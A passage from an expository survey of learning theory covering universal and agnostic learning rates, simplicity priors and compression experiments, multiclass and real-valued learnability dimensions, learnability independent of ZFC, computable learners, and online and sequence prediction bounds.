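*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) drops the assumption that the class H contains near-perfect rules. It measures how far the learner's expected error exceeds the lowest error in H. The same trees separate the cases, but the rates change and finite classes form a separate case.

| Class | Near-perfect rules exist | No such assumption |
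|---|---|---|
| Finite | exponential | exponential |
| Infinite, no infinite Littlestone tree | exponential | just short of exponential |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, no infinite VCL tree | 1/n | slightly faster than 1/√n |
| Infinite VCL tree | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

"Just short of exponential" means that a learner can get arbitrarily close to an exponential rate without reaching it. "Slightly faster than 1/√n" means that the excess error eventually becomes negligible compared with 1/√n, with no guarantee of how much faster it shrinks.

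*Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* shows that empirical risk minimization, which picks a hypothesis with the fewest training mistakes, has only three possible rates: exponential, slightly faster than 1/√n, and arbitrarily slow. A nearly exponential rate is not among them, so on the infinite classes where Hanneke and Moran's method achieves one, empirical risk minimization is much slower on some distributions.

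Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, studied whether a single method can have both a uniform deadline and a fast curve on each distribution, for numerical predictions with squared loss. For M candidate functions, their method takes a weighted average of the candidates' predictions, with weights chosen so that the worst-case excess loss is of order ln(M)/n and the curve is exponential on every distribution. Picking a single candidate cannot match this worst-case rate, since its worst case is of order √(ln(M)/n). For countably infinite classes, they prove that improving one guarantee can require weakening the other.

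*Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026) gives another three-way classification, for a learner that knows in advance which items will come. The learner predicts their labels one at a time, choosing from infinitely many possible labels.

### Weighting simple labellings more heavily

The results so far concern each distribution separately, whereas Wolpert's theorem concerns an average over labellings. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) count errors only on unseen items, as Wolpert does, but reject his equal weighting of labellings. They weight each labelling by the programs that print it, with a program of L bits contributing 2^(−L), so a labelling with a short program gets much more weight than a typical one. Ray Solomonoff introduced this prior for predicting sequences.

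Let the items be all strings of m bits, and let the training data include all but k of them. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for large enough m, some learner has an average error below 1/2 on the remaining k. If all the training labels are 1, the learner predicts 1 for the rest. Otherwise it makes a constant guess that does no worse than chance on average. The first case beats chance because the "all ones" labelling has a short program, so its weight stays above a fixed positive number however large m becomes. A labelling with exceptions among the k unseen items needs a program that specifies where they are, so its weight shrinks toward zero as m grows.

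They describe this result as "extremely weak", since the advantage may be tiny and comes from a single pattern. An unequal weighting alone does not guarantee an advantage, because every learner still ties under some unequal weightings.

Their stronger result is about a learner that finds the simplest labelling of all n items consistent with the labels it has seen. If it sees a small random share θ of the labels, its error on the rest is at most roughly

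2K / (θn)

where K is the complexity of the true labelling in bits, given the items. With 10,000 labels from a million items, a 100-bit labelling gives a bound of 2%. For a 10,000-bit labelling the formula exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The exact bound also contains constants that Lattimore and Hutter put at around 100 to 500 each, which can add several percentage points in this example.

The labelled items have to be a broad sample. Suppose the items are the sixteen strings from 0000 to 1111 and the label is the first bit. A learner that is given only the first eight strings gets only the label 0, so it will probably always predict 0 and get every remaining string wrong. Random selection makes this unlikely. A more serious limitation is that no program can carry out the method exactly, since it requires finding the simplest labelling. Lattimore and Hutter suggest using ordinary compression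 software as an approximation.

### Experiments on networks and real data

Whether any of this helps in practice depends on whether real data are simple and whether practical learners prefer simple rules. Goldblum and colleagues give evidence for both. They start with a theorem that if labels are random, then with high probability no classifier much shorter than the list of labels does appreciably better than guessing. A short classifier that predicted the labels well would amount to a compressed copy of them, and random labels can almost never be compressed.

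Real data do compress. The standard program bzip2 reduced a set of Amazon reviews to 393.2 MB, counting the decompression program, but only to 836.7 MB after the researchers shuffled the data. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.36 GB, and to 9.69 GB after shuffling. To compress labels rather than inputs, the researchers trained networks on tabular and image data and used the networks' predictions to encode the correct labels. For most of the tabular datasets and both image datasets, the code, including the network itself, was much shorter than an uncompressed list of the labels.

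They also gave convolutional networks a task that did not suit their design. They turned each row of a table, such as a record from a flight-delay dataset, into an image with one pixel per feature, and trained small networks on these images. Convolutional networks exploit the relationships between neighbouring pixels in photographs, but neighbouring pixels in these images were not related in that way. The networks still predicted well, and a bound like the one derived above accounted for most of their accuracy.

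The researchers tested directly for a preference for simplicity by generating number sequences from short formulas that used addition, multiplication and integer division. The probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. They also compared 100,000 random binary sequences of length 100 with the same number generated by versions of GPT-2, an earlier model, before and after training.

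| Source of sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 Base, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

Goldblum and colleagues emphasize that even untrained networks prefer simple sequences. This preference is far too large to be due to chance, but it is only 0.36 on a scale of about 100. Almost all of the effect in this test comes from training, and so from data that already have structure.

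Their last experiment combined a small image network, GoogLeNet, with a larger one. They penalized the larger network's weight so that this network counted only where it improved the fit. The figures are test accuracies in percent. The two CIFAR datasets are much smaller than ImageNet.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
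| Swin-B | 74.7 | 64.2 | 83.6 |
| GoogLeNet + ViT | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |
| GoogLeNet + Swin | 93.8 | 75.4 | 83.2 |

Apart from a three-point loss on CIFAR-100, the combinations match the better component or come close to it. This supports the claim that one procedure can serve small and large datasets without a person choosing the model. Only the procedure is general, however, because the researchers trained the networks and fitted the weight separately for each dataset.

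The experiments also bear on where a network's bias comes from. Sterkenburg and Grünwald attribute much of it to stochastic gradient descent. Goldblum and colleagues attribute it mostly to the architecture, citing networks that generalize well after training without random batches or even without gradients.

### Is simplicity just another assumption?

A sceptic can answer that a preference for simple rules is an inductive bias like any other, and that nobody has proved that the world is simple. Lattimore and Hutter concede that it is a bias, but call it universal because it favours no particular style of structure. Goldblum and colleagues also concede that mathematics cannot prove how real datasets are distributed. Their evidence comes from past datasets, so using it to answer the sceptic is open to Hume's charge of circularity.

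The description-length bound needs fewer assumptions than the sceptic suggests. Suppose a 100-bit filter mislabels 3% of 10,000 training messages. Its true error is then at most about 9%, with 95% confidence, whether or not the world is simple. The bound requires independent messages from one source and a code chosen in advance. It does not require short rules to be likelier to be true, so a code that gave its shortest codewords to the most convoluted rules would yield an equally valid bound. A preference for short programs helps only if some short program fits the data, and the learner can tell from the training error whether one does. If none does, the bound is weak but still valid.

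The preference also does not reduce average accuracy in a world without patterns, because all learners there have the same average accuracy on unseen items. It can reduce accuracy when the pattern is short in one programming language and long in another. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, whose effect becomes negligible as the data grow but can be large at realistic sample sizes. If the translation adds 500 bits to the 100-bit filter, the margin at 10,000 examples rises from 6.0 to 14.5 percentage points. Someone has to choose the language before seeing the data, and none of these theorems shows which one is right.

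## Many labels, real values and problems with no dimension

A learner that succeeded on every problem with many labels would also succeed on every problem with two, which the no-free-lunch theorem rules out.

### The embedding argument

Suppose a mail program has to sort messages into folders, and let a and b be two of the folders. Any learner A for folder problems gives us a learner for spam:

1. Rename the labels in the training data, so that "legitimate" becomes a and "spam" becomes b, and give the result to A.
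2. Where A's predictor chooses folder a, predict "legitimate". Where it chooses any other folder, predict "spam".

Whenever A's predictor is right, the translated prediction is right too, so the translation cannot raise the error. But if n is less than half the number of possible messages, there is a noiseless distribution on which the spam learner has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A's error is at least as high on the renamed version of that distribution.

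The same argument works for predicting numbers. If every label is 0 or 1, rounding each prediction to the nearer of the two turns the learner into a binary classifier. When the rounded prediction is wrong, the original prediction was at least 1/2 away from the label, so its squared loss was at least 1/4. The expected squared loss is therefore at least 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, again with probability at least 1/7. In general, the theorem extends to any problem that includes binary classification as a special case, provided the learner gets no information in that case that a binary learner would lack.

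This settles the matter for the class of *all* rules, but not for restricted classes. The VC dimension determines which classes are learnable in binary classification. We need to know whether some other number does the same for richer problems.

### Many labels

The Natarajan dimension extends the VC dimension to many labels by measuring the largest copy of the binary problem inside a class H. H shatters a set in Natarajan's sense if each item can be assigned two different labels so that, for every way of choosing one of the two at each item, H contains a rule that makes those choices. The dimension is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinity if H shatters arbitrarily large sets. With only two labels, it equals the VC dimension.

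By the embedding argument, a class with infinite Natarajan dimension is not PAC learnable. Natarajan showed that the converse holds when the number of labels is finite. As in the binary case, a bound on the number of labellings helps to explain why. With p labels, a class of Natarajan dimension d produces at most

(ep²m / 2d)^d

labellings of m items. For ten folders, twenty messages and d = 1, this allows at most 2,718 of the 10^20 possible labellings. But the bound grows with p, so it is useless when the number of labels is infinite.

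Natarajan asked in 1989 whether his dimension still determines learnability when there are infinitely many labels. Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues proved in *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (2022) that it does not, by constructing a class of Natarajan dimension 1 that is not PAC learnable. This class does not contain a copy of the binary problem on any two inputs, so the embedding argument does not explain why it is unlearnable.

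A small example shows what the Natarajan dimension misses. Suppose a class allows these combinations of folders for two messages:

| | Message 2 in work | Message 2 in family | Message 2 in bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 in work | yes | no | yes |
| Message 1 in family | yes | yes | no |
| Message 1 in bills | no | yes | yes |

The table contains no copy of the binary problem, which would need two rows and two columns with "yes" in all four places where they cross. Yet every row and every column contains two "yes" entries, so knowing one message's folder always leaves two possible folders for the other.

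Brukhim and colleagues call a finite, non-empty set of labellings a *pseudo-cube* if, for each labelling in the set and each item, the set also contains a labelling that differs from it only at that item. The Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension of H is the size of the largest set of items on which H contains a pseudo-cube. In the table, the DS dimension is 2 and the Natarajan dimension is 1.

A learner with n examples fails on a pseudo-cube on 2n items for the same reason as in the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose the examples are drawn uniformly from the items and the correct labelling is chosen at random from the pseudo-cube. Even if the learner knew the labels of all the other items, an unseen item would still have at least two equally likely labels. The learner is therefore wrong on unseen items at least half the time, and at least half the items are unseen, so its average error is again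 at least 1/4. This argument requires a finite set of labellings, since one cannot choose among infinitely many with equal probability. Brukhim and colleagues give an infinite class in which every rule has, for each item, a neighbour that differs from it only at that item, but the class is learnable because its DS dimension is 1.

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved in 2014 that a learnable class must have finite DS dimension. Brukhim and colleagues proved the converse, so a class is PAC learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite. If that dimension is d and some rule in the class makes no errors, their learner's error after n examples is at most of order d^(3/2)/n, ignoring logarithmic factors and a term for the confidence level.

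Brukhim and colleagues start from an older, much weaker method. Given d + 1 labelled items, the method can predict at least one of them correctly from the other d, which guarantees only that its error is at most d/(d + 1), or 91% for d = 10. Standard techniques for improving weak predictors need an error below 50%, so the construction instead combines several weak predictors to produce a short list of labels that very probably includes the right one. Choosing from the list is a problem with a bounded number of labels.

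Empirical risk minimization, which learns every learnable class in the binary case, can fail here. In a standard example, each rule has a finite set A of items. It gives every item in A the label "A", which identifies the whole set, and every other item the label "none". Suppose the true label is always "none". Empirical risk minimization may choose a rule whose set consists of the unseen items, because that rule makes no training mistakes, but the rule can be wrong on at least half of new items. A better learner predicts "none" everywhere until it sees another label, which identifies the rule. For ε = δ = 0.05, this learner needs 60 examples.

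### Real-valued predictions

When rules predict numbers, two rules can differ by a negligible amount, so the dimension has to depend on a scale γ. H shatters a set of items at scale γ if the items can be assigned reference values so that, for every pattern of "above" and "below", some rule in H predicts at least γ above or below each item's reference value, as the pattern requires. The *fat-shattering dimension* at scale γ is the size of the largest set that H shatters at that scale.

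One example is the class of rules on the real line that never decrease and have values between 0 and 1. For such a rule to be at least γ above the reference value at one point and at least γ below the reference value at the next, the second reference value must be at least 2γ higher than the first. At most 1/(2γ) reference values fit between 0 and 1 with these margins, so the dimension is 10 at γ = 0.05 and 50 at γ = 0.01. The dimension grows without limit as γ shrinks, but it is finite at every scale. This class is therefore learnable under squared loss in the agnostic case, where a class is learnable exactly when its dimension is finite at every scale.

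### Learnable problems where training error misleads

For binary classification and regression, learnability is equivalent to *uniform convergence*, which means that with enough data, the training errors of all rules in the class are simultaneously close to their true errors. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) showed that this equivalence fails in a more general setting due to Vapnik. In that setting, a problem consists of a class H, a set of possible data points z and any bounded loss f(h; z), and the learner has to find an h in H with nearly the lowest expected loss. Classification, regression and many clustering problems are special cases.

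In their main example, the learner must find the centre of a distribution inside a ball of radius 1 in a space with infinitely many coordinates. Each data point shows only some of its coordinates, and the loss is the distance from the learner's guess h to the point, measured on those coordinates. Suppose every point is at the origin and a fair coin decides whether each coordinate is visible.

The origin has an expected loss of 0. Any given coordinate stays hidden in all n examples with probability 2^(−n). Since there are infinitely many coordinates, with probability 1 at least one coordinate j stays hidden in every example. The point one unit away from the origin along j therefore has a training loss of 0, although its true loss is 1/2. This holds for every n, so more data do not help. The same effect can occur with finitely many coordinates. With ten examples and 1,024 coordinates, the chance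 that at least one coordinate stays hidden is above 63%.

Empirical risk minimization may choose the bad point, but adding a penalty to the training loss prevents this. The learner minimizes the training loss plus (λ/2)‖h‖², where ‖h‖ is the distance of h from the origin, and λ is reduced as the data grow. The learner then chooses the origin over points that differ from it only in hidden coordinates. For any distribution in this problem, the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues puts the excess loss, with 95% confidence, below 0.19 after 10,000 examples and below 0.018 after a million.

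The method works because it is *stable*, meaning that replacing one training example barely changes its loss on any data point. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a problem in the general setting is learnable exactly when some stable learner gets ever closer to the lowest training loss as the training set grows. This condition is less convenient than the VC dimension, which depends only on the class, because checking it requires finding a suitable learner or proving that none exists.

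### Estimating the maximum

Ben-David, Hrubeš and Moran (2019), in *Learnability can be undecidable*, showed that the existence of a learner can depend on questions that the usual axioms of mathematics leave open. They illustrate their problem, estimating the maximum (EMX), with a website that has to choose one advertisement. Each advertisement appeals to some set of potential visitors, and these sets form a family F. From a sample of visitors drawn from an unknown distribution P, the learner must find a set in F whose probability under P is close to the highest in F. The learner must choose from F because otherwise it could always return the set of all potential visitors.

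In the critical case, the visitors are the numbers between 0 and 1, F contains all finite sets of such numbers, and P is concentrated on some finite set. At least two times in three, the learner must return a finite set that has probability at least 2/3 under P. Returning the sample is not enough, because P may be spread over far more points than the learner has seen.

If the visitors were whole numbers, three draws would be enough. The learner would return every whole number from 0 up to the largest one drawn. It would miss a third or more of the probability only if all three draws fell among the lowest numbers, which together hold at most two-thirds of the probability. The chance of that is at most (2/3)³, or about 30%.

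Infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1 lie below any given positive number, so this method does not return a finite set. The alternatives depend on how many real numbers there are. Two infinite sets have the same size if their members can be paired off. Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, and the continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set has a size between these two.

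If the hypothesis is true, one can reorder the numbers between 0 and 1 so that the set of each number's predecessors is no larger than the set of whole numbers. For each x, fix a numbered list of its predecessors. Given a finite sample, let x be the sample point that comes last in the new order, and let y be the sample point furthest down x's list. Then x and everything on its list up to y form a finite set that contains the whole sample. Two points are therefore enough to reconstruct a finite set that contains the others, whatever the size of the sample.

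A learner can use this by returning the union of the sets that it reconstructs from all pairs of points in its sample. If we draw n + 1 points and set one aside at random, the learner sees the other n. Some pair of the n + 1 points reconstructs a set that contains them all, so the learner can miss the point set aside only if it is in that pair. The expected probability outside the returned set is therefore at most 2/(n + 1). With a sample of 17 points, this bound is 1/9, so the learner misses a third or more of the probability at most one time in three.

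If infinitely many sizes lie between the whole numbers and the real numbers, however, no learner succeeds.

1. Suppose a learner succeeds with d draws, and take any m + 1 points, where m is at least 3d/2. At least one of the points must belong to a finite set that the learner can produce from the others. If not, then under the uniform distribution on these points the learner would cover only points it had drawn, which is less than 2/3 of them.
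2. Now suppose that in a set X one can always recover one of any k + 1 points from the other k. Let Y be a smaller infinite subset of X. Reconstructions from points of Y produce no more points in total than Y has, so some x in X is in none of them. Given k points of Y together with x, the recoverable point cannot be x. If we keep x fixed, we can therefore recover one of any k points in Y from the other k − 1.
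3. Each move to a smaller infinite set reduces the number of points by one. After enough moves, one fixed finite set would have to contain every point of an infinite set, which is impossible.

The problem is therefore learnable exactly when there are only finitely many sizes in between. Gödel and Cohen's work on the continuum hypothesis led to proofs that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is compatible with either finitely or infinitely many. So if ZFC is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute that a learner exists for this problem.

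### Why no dimension can decide every case

From this, Ben-David and colleagues concluded that no dimension decides learnability in general. They counted something as a dimension only if it has *finite character*, meaning that a finite number of items and rules is always enough to show that a class has dimension at least d. For the VC dimension, d items and 2^d rules are enough. The Natarajan and DS dimensions also have finite character, the DS dimension because pseudo-cubes are finite.

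The formal definition of finite character requires a formula that expresses "the dimension is at least d" and refers only to individual members of the domain and of the class. The proof compares two models of set theory that have the same real numbers and the same finite sets of real numbers. The continuum hypothesis is true in the first model, while in the second, infinitely many infinite sizes are smaller than the size of the real numbers. Any dimension of finite character has the same value in both models, but the EMX problem is learnable only in the first.

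The theorem does not rule out dimensions for narrower kinds of problem. *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the argument, listed classification with infinitely many labels as another case without a known dimension. The DS dimension has since been shown to determine which of these problems are learnable. For bandit problems, in which a learner searches for the most rewarding action, *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) used the same definition of a dimension to prove that none exists.

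### Learners that no computer could run

The EMX learner depends on an arrangement of the real numbers that nobody can write down. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, points out that building it takes repeated use of the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain sets exist without giving a way to construct them, so the learner is not an algorithm. Statistical learning theory normally requires learners to be measurable, so that the probability of success is well defined. Ben-David and colleagues avoid this requirement by allowing only distributions for which every set has a probability. Pestov (2020), in *A learning problem whose consistency is equivalent to the non-existence of real-valued measurable cardinals*, reports a proof by Hart that no solution to the EMX problem is measurable in the usual (Borel) sense, and extends the result to a weaker sense of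 measurability. He suggests that the independence may be an artefact of allowing non-measurable learners.

I find this objection convincing as far as machine learning is concerned.

A computer stores every item as a finite string, and finite strings can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The problem is therefore learnable with three draws when the data are digital.

Ben-David and colleagues trace the difficulty to a definition that asks for a learning function instead of an algorithm. In response, Agarwal and colleagues began studying PAC learning with computable learners in 2020. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) describes one of their examples, in which a small VC dimension is no longer enough. The items are whole numbers, and rule hᵢ gives label 1 to the number 2i, and also to 2i + 1 if program i eventually stops when given its own number as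 input. All other items get label 0. The class of these rules has VC dimension 1.

No computable learner can learn this class if it must return a program for a rule in the class. Given enough copies of the example (2i, 1), such a learner would have to return hᵢ, the only rule in the class with label 1 at 2i. Running that program on 2i + 1 would then reveal whether program i stops, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible. A computable learner can succeed if it may return rules outside the class, because it can work with the larger class of all rules that give label 1 to at most two items.

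This escape is not always available. Sterkenburg proves that some classes with finite VC dimension and a computable list of rules have no computable learner, even one that may return any computable rule. He also proves that, when the learner must return a rule from the class and a program must be able to calculate a sufficient sample size, a computable learner exists exactly when the VC dimension is finite and some program carries out empirical risk minimization. In *On computable learning of continuous features*, Ackerman, Asilis and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap for items described by real numbers, with a PAC learnable class that has no learner of this kind.

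Requiring computable learners does not remove independence from ZFC either. Sterkenburg shows that no program can decide, for every class in a suitable computable family, whether the class is learnable. If ZFC settled every such case correctly, a program could decide them all by searching through proofs. So if ZFC proves no false statements about whole numbers, it leaves the learnability of infinitely many classes undecided. These cases arise for the same reason that no set of axioms settles, for every program, whether it stops, and they do not depend on the size of the continuum.

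## Predicting sequences with no limit on how they arise

The guarantees in the last three sections assume that examples come independently from one fixed source. That assumption fails for a text or a series of share prices, where each item depends on the ones before it, and for spam, where senders adapt to the filter. This section considers a learner that must predict each bit in a stream before seeing it and can assume nothing about how the stream arises.

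For any deterministic predictor, some stream makes every prediction wrong. Ask the predictor for its first prediction and let the first bit be the opposite. Reveal that bit, ask for the second prediction, let the second bit be the opposite again, and continue forever. A predictor that starts with 0 and then always repeats the last bit fails in this way on 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which another simple rule predicts perfectly. (If a program computes the predictor, a program can also compute the stream. The next section takes up that case.)

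Forecasting probabilities helps only a little. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, points out that the next bit can always be one the predictor gave a probability of at most 1/2, so that it gives the wrong bit a probability of at least 1/2 at every step. Without assumptions about the sequence, the best guarantee therefore comes from ignoring the data and forecasting 50% each time.

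### The mistake tree

A better guarantee is possible if the labels must follow some rule in a class H. In each round an opponent names an item, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent reveals the label. The opponent can choose items and labels freely, as long as at least one rule in H agrees with all the labels so far.

We can write the opponent's plan as a *mistake tree*, a finite version of the earlier Littlestone tree. Each node holds an item and has two branches, labeled 0 and 1, that lead to the next items. H shatters a tree of depth d if, for each of its 2^d paths, some rule in H gives the items on that path exactly the labels along it. The *Littlestone dimension* of H is the depth of the deepest complete tree that H shatters, or infinity if H shatters complete trees of every depth.

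Littlestone proved in the 1980s that this dimension is the lowest mistake bound a deterministic learner can guarantee, a result that *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) reviews. If the dimension is d, the opponent can force d mistakes by walking down the tree and always taking the branch that contradicts the learner's prediction.

The learner can make at most d mistakes by keeping the set of rules that agree with every label so far. For each new item, it splits this set into the rules that label the item 0 and those that label it 1, and predicts the label of the part with the higher dimension. The two parts cannot both have dimension d, because joining their trees under the new item would produce a tree of depth d + 1. Each mistake therefore leaves a set of lower dimension, and at dimension 0 the remaining rules agree on every item.

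If H shatters a set of d items, it also shatters a tree of depth d in which all nodes on a level name the same item, so the Littlestone dimension is at least the VC dimension. It is at most log₂|H|, because a shattered tree of depth d has 2^d paths and each needs a different rule. For the 2^1000 word-list filters, both bounds are 1,000, so the Littlestone dimension is 1,000. If some filter in the class is perfect, the earlier shortcut, which strikes every word found in a legitimate message off the list, never lets spam through, and each legitimate message it flags shortens the list by at least one word. It therefore achieves the bound of 1,000 mistakes, whatever spammers try.

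### Thresholds on the line

Threshold rules have VC dimension 1, and in the earlier example 74 independent examples were enough to learn one with 5% error and 95% confidence. An opponent can still force unlimited mistakes. The opponent first names 1/2. If the learner predicts 0, the true label is 1, so the threshold lies above 1/2 and the next item is 3/4. If the learner predicts 1, the true label is 0 and the next item is 1/4. The opponent keeps naming the midpoint of the remaining interval, which always contains a possible threshold. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) uses this midpoint tree to show that threshold rules have infinite Littlestone dimension.

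The attack requires numbers of unlimited precision. A class of c thresholds has a Littlestone dimension of log₂(c), rounded down. If a computer stores each item in 64 bits, there are only 2^64 + 1 distinct thresholds on those items, so the learner can limit its mistakes to 64.

Independent draws also defeat the attack. Suppose that the learner predicts 1 only for points no higher than some earlier point with label 1. In round t it errs only if the new point is higher than every earlier point with label 1 and has label 1 itself. All t points are equally likely to be the highest of that kind, so the chance of a mistake is at most 1/t. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected number of mistakes is at most

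1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000 ≈ 9.8

while the opponent can force 10,000. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) gives this gap as the main motivation for studying settings between random and worst-case items.

For some classes, a learner can eventually stop making mistakes, although no fixed number limits how many it makes first. Bousquet and colleagues prove that this is possible on every sequence consistent with H exactly when H has no infinite Littlestone tree. The earlier block rules, each of which marks some messages in a single block as spam, are an example. Their Littlestone dimension is infinite because there are blocks of every size, but the memorizing filter eventually stops making mistakes because it is wrong at most once on each spam message in the relevant block, and the block is finite.

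### Competing with a finite set of experts

Mistake bounds still require a perfect rule. A setting without this requirement has N experts, which may be people, programs or fixed rules, and each expert predicts the next bit. The learner sees their predictions and tries to keep its regret low relative to the best expert.

A deterministic learner cannot do this even with two experts, one who always predicts 0 and one who always predicts 1. If each bit is the opposite of the learner's prediction, the learner is wrong in all 10,000 rounds, while one of the experts is wrong in at most 5,000. The learner therefore has to randomize. The opponent may know the learner's probabilities but has to fix each bit before the learner makes its random choice.

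The *exponential-weights* method starts by giving each expert a weight of 1. In every round the learner picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and copies that expert's prediction. The learner then multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number.

1. Let pₜ be the share of the total weight held by experts who are wrong in round t. This is also the learner's chance of a mistake. The total weight changes by the factor 1 − pₜ + pₜe^(−η), which by an inequality of Hoeffding's is at most e^(−ηpₜ + η²/8).
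2. The total starts at N. After T rounds it is therefore at most N e^(−ηM + η²T/8), where M is the sum of the pₜ, the learner's expected number of mistakes.
3. If the best expert makes L mistakes, that expert alone has weight e^(−ηL), so the total is at least this large.
4. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives M ≤ L + ln(N)/η + ηT/8.

The last two terms are equal when η = √(8 ln(N)/T), and the bound becomes

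M − L ≤ √(T ln(N) / 2)

With 1,024 experts and 10,000 rounds, an expert loses about 7% of its weight with each mistake, and the learner's expected number of mistakes is at most about 186 more than the best expert's. Over a million rounds, the bound on extra mistakes rises to 1,862, but per round it falls from 1.9% to 0.19%.

No other method could do much better. Suppose the bits and all the experts' predictions are coin tosses. Every learner then makes 5,000 mistakes on average in 10,000 rounds, but the best of the 1,024 experts makes about 4,840, so a regret of about 160 is unavoidable.

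The coin-toss case also shows that low regret does not imply accuracy, since the learner's regret is close to the lowest possible but half of its predictions are wrong. If the best expert makes 4,900 mistakes, the bound allows the learner 5,086, slightly more than the number expected from guessing.

The number of experts also matters. If the experts are all the thresholds on the line, an opponent can name midpoints as before and toss a coin for each label. Every learner then makes an average of 5,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, while some threshold makes none. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) notes that the Littlestone dimension determines which mistake and regret bounds are possible.

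### Stationary random sources

Many streams come from a random process whose workings do not change. A source is *stationary* if the probability of each pattern of bits stays the same over time. It is *ergodic* if, in almost every run, each pattern occurs with a long-run frequency equal to its probability. Coin tosses have both properties, as do many processes in which each bit depends on earlier ones. The forecaster now estimates the probability that the next bit is 1, and its error is the distance between that estimate and the true probability given the past bits.

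David Bailey, in a 1976 thesis, and Boris Ryabko, in 1988, showed that no forecaster's error goes to zero on every stationary ergodic source. Bailey never published his proof and Ryabko only sketched his, so Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz supplied a complete one in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series* (1998). For any forecaster, there is such a source on which, with probability at least 1/8, the error is at least 1/4 at infinitely many steps.

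The source in the proof has a hidden counter. The counter always goes from 0 to 1 to 2. From 2 onwards, it either returns to 0 or rises by one, with equal probability. The forecaster sees only a bit determined by the count. The bit is 0 for the counts 0 and 1, and 1 for every even count from 2 up. For each odd count from 3 up, the bit is chosen to make prediction hard.

1. When the counter first reaches 8, say, nothing in the past reveals the bit for 9.
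2. If that bit is 0, the next bit is certain to be 0, because the counter moves either to 0 or to 9. If the bit for 9 is 1, the next bit is 1 with probability 1/2.
3. Any forecast is at least 1/4 away from 0 or from 1/2. Whichever of these errors is more probable for the given forecaster, we choose the bit for 9 that produces it.
4. The counter starts at 0 with probability 1/4, so the chosen error occurs with probability at least 1/8. Repeating the choice for every odd count from 3 up gives infinitely many occasions, and with probability at least 1/8 the forecaster errs on infinitely many of them.

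These occasions become very rare. The counter takes about a million steps to reach 20 for the first time, and by then the forecaster has met only about ten such occasions. Weaker guarantees are therefore still possible. Györfi and colleagues explain that a forecaster can have an error that is probably small at any given late step, on every stationary ergodic source. Donald Ornstein showed in 1978 how to estimate the chances for one fixed bit from an ever longer record of what came before it, with an error that goes to zero with probability 1. Györfi and colleagues call the known algorithms for this "terribly unwieldy".

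Prediction is easier when only the last few bits affect the next one and their number is known. The forecaster can then use how often each bit followed the same few bits in the past. But this method needs a finite set of possible values. When a source can produce infinitely many values, every forecaster fails on some source in which the next value depends only on the current one, because new values keep appearing.

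### Mixture predictors

The average error of a suitable mixture of forecasters goes to zero over time on every stationary source. Log loss is a convenient measure of error. A forecaster that gave probability p to the bit that occurred loses log₂(1/p) bits, so a forecast of 50% always loses 1 bit.

A mixture predictor combines a list of sources μ₁, μ₂, … with positive weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to 1. It forecasts as if one source, drawn at random according to the weights, had generated the stream. Sources that gave the past a high probability gain influence. The mixture gives any sequence at least wₖ times the probability that μₖ gives it, so its total loss exceeds that of μₖ by at most log₂(1/wₖ) bits. With 1,024 equally weighted sources, this bound is 10 bits however long the stream, whereas the bound on extra mistakes in the previous setting grew with √T.

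One of the oldest examples is Laplace's rule for a coin of unknown bias, which assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to a 1 after k ones in n tosses. It mixes all possible biases equally. Its total loss is at most log₂(n + 1) bits above that of the best fixed bias.

Boris Ryabko's mixture for stationary sources combines forecasters with memories of every length. A forecaster with a memory of two bits can apply Laplace's rule separately after 00, 01, 10 and 11. Learning the frequencies this way adds at most 80 bits of loss over a million steps, or 0.00008 bits per step. Longer memories approximate a stationary source increasingly well, and for each length the extra loss per step from learning the frequencies becomes negligible. *Bounds for Algorithmic Mutual Information and a Unifilar Order Estimator* (2020) gives the full argument that the mixture's average loss approaches the lowest possible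 value on every stationary ergodic source.

Daniil Ryabko extends the idea to an arbitrary family C of sources, including families too large to list. For any predictor at all, he proves, some mixture of countably many members of C has an expected total loss that exceeds the predictor's by at most

8 log₂(n) + (a much smaller term)

after n steps, whichever source in C generates the data. For a million steps the main term is 159 bits. If any predictor does well on the whole family, some mixture does nearly as well. The theorem gives no method for finding the mixture, and the best achievable loss may be high. If C contains every individual sequence, for instance, nothing has a better guarantee than forecasting 50%.

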